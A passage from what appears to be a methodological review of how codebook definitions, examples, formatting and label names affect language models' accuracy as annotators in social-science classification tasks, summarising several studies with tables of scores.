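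Promises were unusual in that the definition added 1 point and the 21 examples about 15. The examples should have helped little if GPT 5.4 already knew what a promise was, so it seems more likely that the annotators drew the line between a promise and empty talk in a particular place, and that the examples showed where better than the written rules did.

The results with reasoning show the same pattern. Reasoning raised accuracy on promises to 82.7% with one line of instructions, but accuracy with both reasoning and the codebook was 73.0%, a statistically significant drop of 9.7 points. One explanation is that applying the written rules carefully produces different labels from those the annotators chose. The annotators' low initial agreement is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

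Reasoning can partly make up for a missing codebook at least sometimes, although Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that it can't. Their conclusion clearly holds for the voting game, where reasoning without the definition lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, but on the other two tasks it raised accuracy by 9.5 and 19.7 points. With the codebook, reasoning didn't significantly improve GPT 5.4's accuracy on any task. It did help the three other models on promises, by 6.5 to 9.4 points, and Qwen 9B in the voting game, by 10.5 points.

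*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also compared definitions with examples, using older models on political texts. For each text, software searched thousands of human-labelled texts and added the 8 to 20 most similar ones to the prompt as examples. The scores are weighted F1, the average of each category's F1, with common categories counting more.

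| Texts | Model | Label names only | Codebook only | Similar examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.555 |
| Party manifestos | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.443 | 0.485 | 0.610 |
| US protests | Mistral 7B | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.710 |
| US protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.685 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral 7B | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.778 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.805 |

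Examples did better than the codebook in every row. The codebook clearly helped with reports of violence in Pakistan, but it made no real difference for protests, where labels such as "rally" and "march" are ordinary words. (The manifesto comparison is less clean, because the codebook prompt generally listed only the 30 entries closest to the text, and the right one was missing about 6% of the time.)

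However, most of the gain from examples may not depend on the model understanding the categories. Mishra and colleagues also labelled each text without a language model, using the most common label among the similar examples retrieved for it. For Mistral, this vote recovered 75% of the gain from adding examples to the codebook in the manifesto task and 93% in the violence task. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. Similar examples mostly show the model how people labelled nearly the same text, which is useful but requires a large labelled collection. Çelebi and Penczynski used the same examples for every message, so the benefit of those examples can't come from matching each message to similar ones.

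### Filler, formatting and rewording

Adding a definition also makes the prompt longer, which might itself change the answers. Çelebi and Penczynski therefore expanded their codebooks by 50% to 275%, once with relevant elaboration and once with irrelevant text of the same length. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.4. Both affected the smaller models when the prompt had no examples, but the effects largely disappeared when examples were included.

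Adding irrelevant text to a complete codebook is harmless for GPT 5.4. The 34-point gain in the voting game probably came from the codebook's content, since filler is unlikely to teach a model level-*k* theory. Testing this directly would require replacing the codebook with filler of equal length, which the irrelevant-text test didn't do.

They then changed the prompt's presentation but not its content. The formatting tests replaced headers and bullet lists with four other layouts, including plain prose. The framing tests added or removed a role (such as a "behavioral economist" with relevant expertise) and a sentence about the general task. The counts below are the number of comparisons in which accuracy changed significantly (*p* < 0.001), totaled over the four models and three tasks.

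| Change | One-line prompt | Full codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Framing | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

With the one-line prompt, the effects of framing had no consistent direction. Framing helped Qwen 9B in four of nine comparisons and hurt Qwen 397B in four of nine, so these results don't support any general advice. With the full codebook, framing almost never had a significant effect, and a role alone never did. Three of the six exceptions were gains of about 3 points for GPT 5.4 from the general task sentence, which names the kind of game and so arguably adds information.

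Rewording the full prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back changed every model's accuracy by less than 1 point when the prompts had no examples. GPT 5.4 did about as well with the original codebook, which included payment details and software instructions for the annotators, as with the cleaned version.

### Taking a codebook apart

Halterman and Keith gave Mistral 7B a codebook and removed it piece by piece. The codebook covered 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, and they had rewritten it so that every category had a one-sentence definition, a clarification, a negative clarification (what doesn't count), a positive example and a negative example. The prompt ended with a reminder to write only the name of the best label.

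| Prompt | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Without the output reminder | 0.42 |
| Definitions and label names only | 0.20 |
| Label names only | 0.29 |

With everything else already removed, deleting the definitions too raised the score from 0.20 to 0.29. The test used about 4,500 reports, so random variation in the sample can't explain a difference that large. Halterman and Keith cautiously suggest that the model may not have been fully following the definitions.

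A short definition can also be worse than none if it depends on the parts that were cut. The prompt, which Halterman and Keith (2024) print in an earlier version of the paper, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single informal crowd that becomes violent. It defines a violent political demonstration as a crowd that mobilises in response to a political event and becomes violent at some point. An angry crowd outside a police station could fit both. The clarifications separate the categories by saying that a clash with the police is generally a demonstration and a clash between two non-state groups is a riot. Without them, the definition of a riot covers events that the codebook puts in other categories, and the model might classify those events correctly if it were given only the word "riot".

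The missing output reminder complicates the comparison further. Removing only that reminder lowered the score by 0.11, a larger change than many definitions make, and the two lowest scores both come from prompts without it. Halterman and Keith's program recorded the first valid label in the output, so an answer that began by discussing the wrong category would count as an error. Mishra and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same model and reports, but kept the instruction to return only a label. Prompts with label names alone scored 0.44, and prompts with the codebook scored 0.55. Their prompts differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that much of the fall to 0.20 and 0.29 came from the form of the answers.

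The reversal shows that the effect of a definition depends on what else is in the prompt, so deleting parts one after another in a fixed order can misstate how much each part contributes. It doesn't show that definitions are harmful, because the full codebook still had the best score and the experiment never removed only the definitions. The experiment also tested just six of the 64 possible combinations of parts, with one small model and one codebook.

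### Familiar and technical constructs

A definition should help most when the category's name makes its meaning least clear. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified what one political actor did to another. The researchers scored the same answers at three levels of detail, using macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight.

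| Categories | Label names only | Enriched codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (cooperation or conflict) | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| 4 (verbal or material, of each) | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| 15 (threaten, protest, yield and so on) | 0.457 | 0.633 |

Cooperation is easy to tell from conflict, so the codebook helped little with that distinction. The finer categories follow conventions that a reader has to be told. Under this codebook, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. A model that relies on the words "hunger strike" will probably label all three as protest.

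A compact codebook with short definitions scored 0.574 on the 15 categories. The enriched version raised the score by a further 0.06. It added examples, rules for neighbouring categories and guidance on distinguishing actions that had happened from those only promised. He and colleagues didn't test these additions separately, so it's unclear which of them produced the gain.

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, found a less clear pattern with models from 2023. They tested every combination of four prompt features: with or without a definition, a label or numerical scores as output, with or without a request for an explanation, and long or concise wording. This gave 16 prompts for each of four tasks, except sentiment, which had eight because the original dataset supplied no definition. They ran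 the prompts on three models and collected 362,928 labels. The table gives accuracy without and with the definition, averaged over the other features.

| Task | Falcon 7B | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 31.4 → 24.2 | 82.7 → 81.1 | 69.5 → 73.1 |
| Stance towards a rumour | 7.4 → 7.3 | 61.7 → 60.9 | 61.8 → 61.5 |
| Framing of news about guns | 37.7 → 38.1 | 62.1 → 76.3 | 53.2 → 67.8 |

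Only GPT-3.5's gain of nearly 15 points on news frames is both large and trustworthy. The task has nine frames, such as "public opinion" and "economic consequences", and a headline could often fit several, so it makes sense that definitions helped.

PaLM 2's similar gain in accuracy on the same task is misleading, because its accuracy with definitions was based on only about 76 of more than 10,000 answers. Accuracy covered only answers in the requested format, and with definitions in the prompt PaLM 2 gave such answers less than 1% of the time, often because it refused. Its F1, which weighted the nine frames equally, was no better with definitions (0.53) than without them (0.54).

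No model improved on rumour stance, but none was doing well either, given that always answering "comment" would have been right 84% of the time. Falcon labelled harmless comments as toxic so often that it scored far below the 83% it would have got by always answering "no", so its results are weak evidence about definitions.

These models are obsolete, and the main lesson that still applies is about missing answers. A definition can change how often a model gives a usable answer, and a study that drops the unusable ones may mistake this for a change in the model's judgement. The published version, *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), added GPT-4o and still found that accuracy depended on the prompt. All four models were less accurate when asked for numerical scores instead of labels.

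A construct can also be both technical and familiar. The Big Five personality traits (extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness) come from academic psychology, but many textbooks and websites describe them. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) had GPT-4o rate these traits in the people who wrote 2,347 student essays and 294 collections of tweets, using an eleven-point scale from −0.5 to +0.5. The basic prompt named the five traits and a standard text on them. The researchers then added one of five kinds of description: the items of a 44-question personality test, those of a 10-question test, 100 adjectives, a list of frequently used descriptive words, or six facets of each trait.

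Four of the five descriptions gave almost the same results as the basic prompt. The facets did only slightly better overall. On the essays, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the writers' own questionnaire scores went from 0.276 to 0.261 for extraversion and from 0.239 to 0.248 for agreeableness. GPT-4o also rated the writers as far more neurotic than they rated themselves, by 0.39 on average, and the facets reduced the gap only to 0.35.

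Part of the explanation is probably that GPT-4o already knew the definitions. But with correlations this low, it is also possible that twenty minutes of free writing contains little evidence of a person's traits, in which case no definition could help much. The test also doesn't show how GPT-4o would rate the traits with no indication of what they mean, because even the basic prompt named a particular theory.

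The useful distinction is whether the model learned the researcher's version of the construct in training. Whether the term is technical is a poor guide to this. For example, "protest" is an everyday word with several competing definitions, while "conscientiousness" is a technical term with a fairly standard one.

### How much detail a model can use

More detail doesn't help every model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave three people and 13 models a revised codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with them, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B agreed less. Like the smaller models in Çelebi and Penczynski's study, these two may have been unable to apply the longer instructions consistently.

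Longer definitions aren't always clearer, either. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, developed prompts for rating empathy, rapport and similar qualities in therapy transcripts, mainly with GPT-4o-mini. They found that simplifying a definition's wording reduced noise more than elaborating it did. They observed this while drafting the prompts and didn't run a controlled comparison, but it fits the finding that extra elaboration didn't help GPT 5.4 once the codebook was complete.

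### Is sensitivity to wording only a symptom?

Çelebi and Penczynski argue from their results that the sensitivity to wording reported in other studies is probably an artefact of underspecified prompts or small models.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* supports the first half of this at the lower end of the range. It compared ten wordings of a minimal prompt, which for sentiment might be the text followed by "Sentiment:", with ten wordings of a prompt that stated the task and listed the labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically varied by 20 to 30 percentage points between the minimal wordings and by 2 to 3 points between the fuller ones. AG News was one exception, where the fuller prompts did worse with every model and in several cases their accuracy varied more. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the problems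 were mostly in versions not trained to follow instructions.

Çelebi and Penczynski's one-line prompts are about as detailed as the fuller prompts in that study, and their results show the same pattern continuing as prompts become more detailed. Replacing the one-line prompts with a full codebook cut the number of significant formatting and framing effects from 30 to 6.

But their test compares accuracy, and two prompts can be equally accurate while giving many texts different labels. The lack of significant effects therefore doesn't show that the labels stayed the same.

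The setting was also favourable, as Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge. Players in an experiment write about a narrow subject under known rules, and the codebooks are based on a formal theory. Tweets, speeches and therapy sessions are messier, and many social-science codebooks are closer to Çelebi and Penczynski's one-line prompt than to their full one.

The evidence against the claim comes mainly from capable models that give ratings on a scale. In JudgeSense, rewording the prompt changed about a fifth of Claude Haiku 4.5's coherence ratings, although the model almost always gave the same rating when the wording stayed the same. But none of those prompts defined coherence, so the result contradicts the claim less than it seems to. Brucks and Toubia found strong order and label effects when they asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 similarity questions. That result is also weaker evidence against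 the claim if the prompts didn't say in what respect two items should be similar.

Other results are harder to explain by a missing definition. A detailed rubric hardly reduced the effect of Jo and colleagues' changes to a toxicity scale, and Wang and colleagues' reversed sentiment scale still affected GPT-5.4 even when it was given 25 solved examples. These results don't refute the claim about wording, because altering a scale is a bigger change than rewording a sentence. But they show that a capable model with a fairly detailed prompt can still respond to features that shouldn't matter.

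The levels of strategic reasoning are ordered too, so an ordered scale isn't enough to cause the problem. But the theory gives a rule for each of those levels, and there is no comparable rule for when a slightly disjointed summary drops from a 4 to a 3 for coherence. A fuller definition might therefore stabilise judgements about what counts as gratitude or toxicity more than judgements about how much of it there is. To check, researchers could add a definition and a description of each score to the coherence prompts in JudgeSense and measure exact agreement again.

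He and colleagues partially tested the claim with small models. Reversing the order of the entries in their enriched codebook changed 21.2% of the labels on a subset of 312 texts, even though every definition was still there. Detail alone didn't make these models stable, which is consistent with the claim only because the claim makes a separate exception for small models.

Çelebi and Penczynski also suggest that a prompt is probably well specified if reformatting and rewording it leave the labels unchanged. Their own promise task shows that such stability doesn't guarantee an adequate definition. Rewording the full codebook barely changed GPT 5.4's accuracy, but accuracy was only 74%, and adding 21 examples raised it to 88%. A model can also be stable because it doesn't use the definition and relies on the label's usual meaning, as Mishra and colleagues found models often do when the two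 conflict.

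## Replacing one definition with another

Removing a definition can't always show whether a model was applying it. Suppose a model gives the happy letter about the operation a 1 for gratitude, whether or not the definition includes the sentence that rules out mere pleasure. The model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have learned the same rule in training. Replacing the definition distinguishes these cases. If a second definition counts pleasure at a good outcome as gratitude, a model that applies it should rate the letter higher, while a model that relies on its own idea of gratitude will give the same rating under both.

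Published definitions can conflict in the same way. *What is a protest anyway?* compares four definitions of a protest. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) excludes events where the protesters are violent, while the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) includes them, so a crowd smashing shop windows counts as a protest only in the CCC's dataset. Neither definition is more accurate, because researchers wrote them for different purposes.

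### Competing definitions of six concepts

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 definitions from codebooks and earlier studies, five for protest and four for each of five other concepts. It also includes two paraphrases of each of seven definitions, with the rules unchanged, for a total of 39 prompts. Prompts for the same concept differ only in the definition.

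Three models labelled every text INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or INDETERMINATE, with the last label for texts that lack a fact the definition depends on, such as the size of a crowd. There were 4,908 news-derived texts for protest and assassination, and the assassination texts were also used for terrorism. Each of the other concepts had 600 texts.

For two definitions *d* and *d*′, the disagreement is the share of texts that get different labels:

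δ(*d*, *d*′) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y*(*u*, *d*) ≠ *y*(*u*, *d*′)]

Here *y*(*u*, *d*) is the model's label for text *u* under definition *d*, *N* is the number of texts, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Definition sensitivity is the average of δ over all pairs of competing definitions (10 pairs for protest and 6 for each other concept). The paraphrase floor is the average of δ over pairs of wordings of the same definition.

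Each cell below gives definition sensitivity, then the paraphrase floor, as percentages of texts.

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
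| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Definition sensitivity ranged from 2.9% to 61.0% and the floor from 1.4% to 22.2%. Sensitivity was higher than the floor in all 18 cases. With Gemma, changing the definition of protest altered 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing it did. The ratio was 5.1 with Qwen and 3.9 with Sonnet.

A perfect rater's sensitivity would equal the share of texts for which the definitions call for different labels, so a high sensitivity isn't good or bad in itself. That share depends on the definitions and the texts. Switching between the two most similar protest definitions changed the labels of 10% to 20% of texts, depending on the model, and switching between the two least similar changed 61% to 72%. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases among the protest and assassination texts, which probably raised the figures for protest,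 assassination and terrorism. The hate speech figures are low at least partly because no model labelled more than 3.3% of the comments as hate speech under any definition, so switching definitions could change only a few labels.

### Signs that the models applied the rules

One of the texts describes about a dozen people protesting outside a high school to ask a school board member to resign. The event meets ACLED's definition, which requires at least three participants, but not that of the Mass Mobilization Protest Data (MMPD), which requires at least 50. All three models answered INCLUDE under the first definition and EXCLUDE under the second, and all three gave the 50-person minimum as the reason for excluding it. A general idea of what a protest is would not explain the change. But Mamaev and colleagues picked this text because all three models changed their answers, so it doesn't show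 how often models apply such a rule correctly.

The share of protest texts labelled INCLUDE is better evidence. The table also covers the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive (CNTS) and two editions of the CCC's definition.

| Definition | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNTS | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| MMPD | 11.4% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| ACLED | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| CCC, 2024 | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
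| CCC, 2021 | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

The order is the same in all three models, but the labels also depend on the model. Under ACLED's definition, Sonnet found more than twice as many protests as Qwen.

The two CCC editions allow a stricter check because the 2024 edition no longer covers labour strikes. Switching to it should change labels from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE and hardly ever the reverse, whereas noise would change them in both directions. Gemma changed 264 labels in the expected direction and 10 in the other, Qwen 284 and 8, and Sonnet 309 and 14.

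Sonnet moved the most labels from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE, but its share of INCLUDE labels fell by only 1.7 points, or about 55 texts. About 240 more texts must therefore have moved from INDETERMINATE to INCLUDE than the other way. A narrower definition shouldn't turn unclear cases into protests unless the new edition also clarified something, so some of Sonnet's changes probably had nothing to do with strikes.

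The assassination definitions allow a similar check that needs no human labels. One definition counts an attack only if the target dies, and is otherwise the same as the Global Terrorism Database's definition. Anything that meets the narrower definition must therefore also meet the broader one. When a model included a text under the narrower definition, it also included it under the broader one 90.4% to 95.5% of the time. The remaining cases are contradictions, but noise could explain them, because paraphrasing alone changed 12% to 15% of the labels on these texts.

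Part of the paraphrase floor is noise too. When Mamaev and colleagues reran a few batches on Sonnet with identical prompts, 5.0% of the protest labels and 12.2% of the assassination labels changed. Sonnet's paraphrase floor for assassination was 12.1%, so rewording may have had no effect of its own there, but the repeat test covered only 182 labels. The researchers assumed that Gemma and Qwen would repeat their answers exactly at temperature zero, and a run on different hardware and software reproduced about 99% of their labels on four of the concepts.

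These directional checks are stronger evidence of rule-following than the gap between sensitivity and the floor. Competing definitions also differ in length, vocabulary and emphasis, probably much more than paraphrases of one definition do, and a model could react to those differences without applying any rule. Mamaev and colleagues had planned a more direct measure, the disagreement on each point where two definitions conflict, such as the minimum crowd size, but they reported the overall averages instead.

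### Why 61% for fake news isn't rule-following

Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news is the highest sensitivity in the study, but it comes from labelling whole batches alike. The texts were single-sentence claims. Some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the outlet that published the story, which a lone sentence doesn't contain. Sonnet received the 600 claims in 12 batches of 50 and labelled them as follows:

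| Source of the definition | Sonnet's labels |
|---|---|
| Allcott and Gentzkow | EXCLUDE for almost every claim |
| Lazer and colleagues | INDETERMINATE for 4 batches, EXCLUDE for 8 |
| Gelfert | INDETERMINATE for almost every claim |
| Zhou and Zafarani | INDETERMINATE for almost every claim |

This pattern is enough to reproduce the headline figure. The first two definitions disagree on 4 of the 12 batches, or 33% of claims. The first disagrees with each of the last two on about 100% of claims, and the second disagrees with each of them on 67%. The last two agree completely. The average across the six pairs is (33 + 100 + 100 + 67 + 67 + 0) / 6, or about 61%.

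The floor of 22.2% comes from the same four batches. Under both paraphrases of the definition from Lazer and colleagues, Sonnet labelled every claim EXCLUDE. The original wording therefore disagrees with each paraphrase on 33% of claims, while the paraphrases agree with each other. The average disagreement across the three pairs of wordings is 22%. When the researchers reran one of the four batches with the original wording, all 50 labels changed to EXCLUDE.

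Applying a definition means telling texts that meet it from texts that don't, but Sonnet hardly distinguished one claim from another. INDETERMINATE may be the right label for most of these claims, and the other two models gave it to about three quarters or more of them under every definition. The result also amounts to 12 observations rather than 600. When Mamaev and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the gap between sensitivity and floor was 17.8 to 59.7 percentage points.

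### Three questions about the same startup

A prompt can also change what the model judges by asking about a different quality. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had a language model take an investor's viewpoint and choose between two descriptions of a startup's business model. They asked which was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea and which was better written, and sampled 20 answers to each question.

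The results for success and idea quality differed by only 0.3 percentage points, while both differed from the result for writing quality by 12 to 13 points. Camuffo and colleagues call this a sign of construct failure, in which the model rates whatever quality the prompt suggests instead of the one the researcher wants to measure. But a weaker plan can be better written, so the result for writing quality can reasonably differ from the other two. Those two may be close because the model treats "likely to succeed" and "a better idea" as the same thing, or because one plan was better in both respects. A single pair of descriptions isn't enough to tell which.

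The study also included a kind of paraphrase test, which weakens the finding. Restructuring the clauses of the success question, supposedly without changing its meaning, moved the result by 8 to 28 points relative to the other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms moved it by only about 3 points. The difference between asking about success and asking about writing is therefore within the range that rewording alone produced.

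### Definitions borrowed from another dataset

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the wrong definition. They gave nine models definitions from other datasets and compared the labels with those from a prompt that named only the task. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, a post about the research (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), explains that "you are awful at this" might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

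The breadth of the definition affected how often the models applied the label. They applied it too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points, under two hate speech definitions that required an attack on someone's identity, and too often, by 9 to 13 points, under two broad definitions of toxicity. Their stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% with each definition and 87% with none. Researchers therefore can't use stated confidence to detect a wrong definition in the prompt, and there is no reason to expect that they could, because the model has no information about which definition they intended.

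One borrowed definition had a higher average accuracy than the matching definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), but the two averages aren't comparable because they cover different datasets. The borrowed definition came from a dataset of Fox News comments, so its average leaves out that dataset, where the models did poorly. The average for the matching definitions includes it.

The study found that extra information corrected 34.8% of wrong labels, but this figure pools every kind of addition, including five borrowed definitions for each dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a better prompt. The matching definition alone did no better. It changed 11.3% of labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Because the tasks were yes-or-no, about 6.5% of all labels went from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. Since 19.7% were wrong to begin with, the matching definition corrected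 about a third of the errors.

The added information helped less often when models had been more confident. It corrected 52% of the errors made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but only 21% of those made with more than 90%. In a separate test, models received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, all within one conversation. After all three steps, they had corrected 18.7% of a sample of errors. The models could see their earlier answers and confidence scores throughout, which may have made them less likely to change those answers. Starting a new conversation with the full prompt may work better, although the two tests differ in other ways.

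A model can appear to follow a new definition when it has only become more or less willing to apply the label. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) assembled definitions from interchangeable clauses, so the effect of a single clause can be measured. One clause excluded attacks on a person's personality, ideas or opinions. Adding it to a definition that already covered implicit hate speech lowered Mistral 7B's error rate on harmless texts that look hateful from 28.4% to 26.0%. It also raised the error rate on hate speech with disguised spellings from 19.8% to 24.2%, although the clause has nothing to do with spelling. These changes seem to come more from the model becoming reluctant to label anything as hate speech than from it applying the exception.

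### Names attached to the wrong definitions

A harsher test keeps the definitions but swaps their names. He and colleagues did this with their codebook of 15 kinds of political action. For example, they gave the definition of a protest the name MOBILIZE, so a model that followed the codebook would label a protest MOBILIZE. In a second test, they replaced the names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. The table gives averages for their four small models on 312 texts. The first column is accuracy and the other two are weighted F1, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

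| Prompt | Original names | Neutral names | Exchanged names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Enriched codebook, with reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Relevant parts of the codebook only | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |
| One example per category, no full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

When the names were exchanged, every score fell below 0.20. In one case, AID was the name given to the definition of a threat, but a model still labelled a North Korean threat THREATEN. Mamaev and colleagues also cite this result, from an earlier version of the same paper, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

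The test was partly unfair because He and colleagues changed the name at the head of each entry but left the original names elsewhere in the prompt. For example, the instruction for the enriched codebook still stated that peacekeepers sent to help count as AID and not MOBILIZE, so a model that followed it would lose marks. As He and colleagues acknowledge, we therefore can't tell how much the low scores are due to the words' usual meanings and how much to the contradictory instructions.

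The results with neutral names are more informative. Models given definitions still scored 0.52 to 0.63, while those given only one example per category fell to 0.15, so even these small models could use definitions when the names contained no useful information.

He and colleagues adapted these tests from Halterman and Keith, who found that Mistral 7B and Llama 8B also did worse with neutral or exchanged names. Halterman and Keith also ran a test in which prior knowledge couldn't help. They added a note to the codebook saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present. Both models did poorly, so misleading names weren't the only reason they had trouble with definitions.

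*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) included a larger model, GPT-4. One task was to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers tried every way of assigning the three definitions to the three label names and scored the model's answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct assignment and averaged 0.74 over the five wrong ones.

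Mohammadi and colleagues take such drops as evidence that models rely heavily on the definitions they get. That makes sense only if the original labels count as correct, and on that scoring the drop is surprisingly small. Three of the five wrong assignments swap two definitions and leave the third in place, so a model that followed them perfectly would match a third of the original labels and score 0. The other two move all three definitions, so the model would match none and score −0.5. Its average over the five would be −0.2, whereas GPT-4 scored 0.74, so GPT-4 must have mostly kept the usual meanings.

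GPT-4's score stayed at 0.83 with slightly incorrect definitions, in which entailment meant only that the second sentence was possibly true. Many "neither" pairs meet that condition, so a model that followed the definition should have relabelled them. When the definitions flatly contradicted the label names, GPT-4 declined to answer.

### How both findings can be true

The models in Mamaev and colleagues' study changed many labels when the definition changed, mostly in the right direction where the direction could be checked. In the mismatched tests, the models mostly kept to the usual meanings of the names. The simplest explanation is that a definition can move the boundary of a concept more easily than it can give a word an unrelated meaning. The ordinary meaning of "protest" doesn't settle whether twelve people are enough, so a model can easily follow the codebook's answer, but calling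 a threat "aid" contradicts what the model has learned about both words.

The answer format also matters. Mamaev and colleagues asked for INCLUDE or EXCLUDE, words that have no meaning specific to protests. Their prompts were therefore closer to the test with neutral names, where even small models did fairly well, than to the test with exchanged names.

Definition sensitivity counts all changed labels, right or wrong, whereas the exchanged-name score counts only right answers. Sonnet could therefore reach 61% sensitivity on fake news without judging individual claims. A model that became confused and changed half its labels would look sensitive on the first measure but fail on the second.

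Differences between the models may also explain part of the contrast. The mismatched tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters or older ones such as GPT-4, while Mamaev and colleagues used larger and newer ones. None of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same models. Testing Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Sonnet 5 on a prompt with the names exchanged throughout, including in the instructions, would show how much of the failure is due to the models being small or old.

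This suggests that adding a sentence to the gratitude prompt to exclude mere pleasure has a good chance of working, because many people already distinguish the two. Defining "gratitude" to include a resentful sense of debt would be riskier. A neutral name for that construct, such as "category A", would probably be safer, though in He and colleagues' tests neutral names seemed to reduce accuracy somewhat when the original names fitted their definitions.

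## Trying many prompts and choosing among them

In a sweep, researchers write several versions of each part of a prompt and combine them into dozens of prompts. They run every prompt on the same texts and score the labels against human ones. The spread of the scores indicates how much the choice of prompt can matter, and researchers can use the prompt that scored highest. But someone who has no human labels, or who wants a particular conclusion, can run the same sweep and keep the prompt that gives the result they like best.

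### Fifty prompts for each construct

Anglin and colleagues tried many prompts for each of three constructs, using about 800 texts per construct. The texts for gratitude were Reddit posts, and those for positive meaning making and negative core beliefs came from young women's reflective writing about their lives. Positive meaning making is reporting a good change that resulted from a bad experience. Negative core beliefs are broad negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world.

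For each construct, they wrote three to five versions of the context, the task instruction and the definition, along with 8 to 15 optional rules about what to include or exclude. They then built 50 prompts by randomly choosing one context (which could be blank), one instruction, one definition and any number of the rules. Every prompt ended with the same request for a yes-or-no answer.

They divided the writers into three equal groups (training, development and test), so no writer's texts appeared in more than one. They used the training texts to pick the best and worst of the 50 prompts, the development texts to compare prompting techniques, and the test texts to check the final choice. The table gives F1 on the development texts.

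| Construct | Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Best, with persona | Best, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | GPT 5.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gratitude | Llama 3.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning making | GPT 5.4 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Meaning making | Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Negative core beliefs | GPT 5.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
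| Negative core beliefs | Llama 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Whichever of the 50 prompts scores best on a set of texts does so partly by luck. These scores come from new texts, so that luck doesn't inflate the gaps between the best and worst prompts. All the gaps are statistically significant except the smallest, for meaning making with GPT 5.4. But most researchers wouldn't write the worst prompt, and the best prompt was significantly better than the median one only for gratitude.

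A persona, such as "You are an expert annotator", changed the best prompt's score by at most 0.01. The effect of asking the model to reason first ranged from −0.02 to +0.06. Solved examples helped more. Adding four to ten of them raised the score of GPT 5.4's worst prompt for negative core beliefs from 0.55 to 0.81, but added only 0.03 on average to the best prompts. Anglin and colleagues chose each set of examples from 50 random sets, many of which lowered the score.

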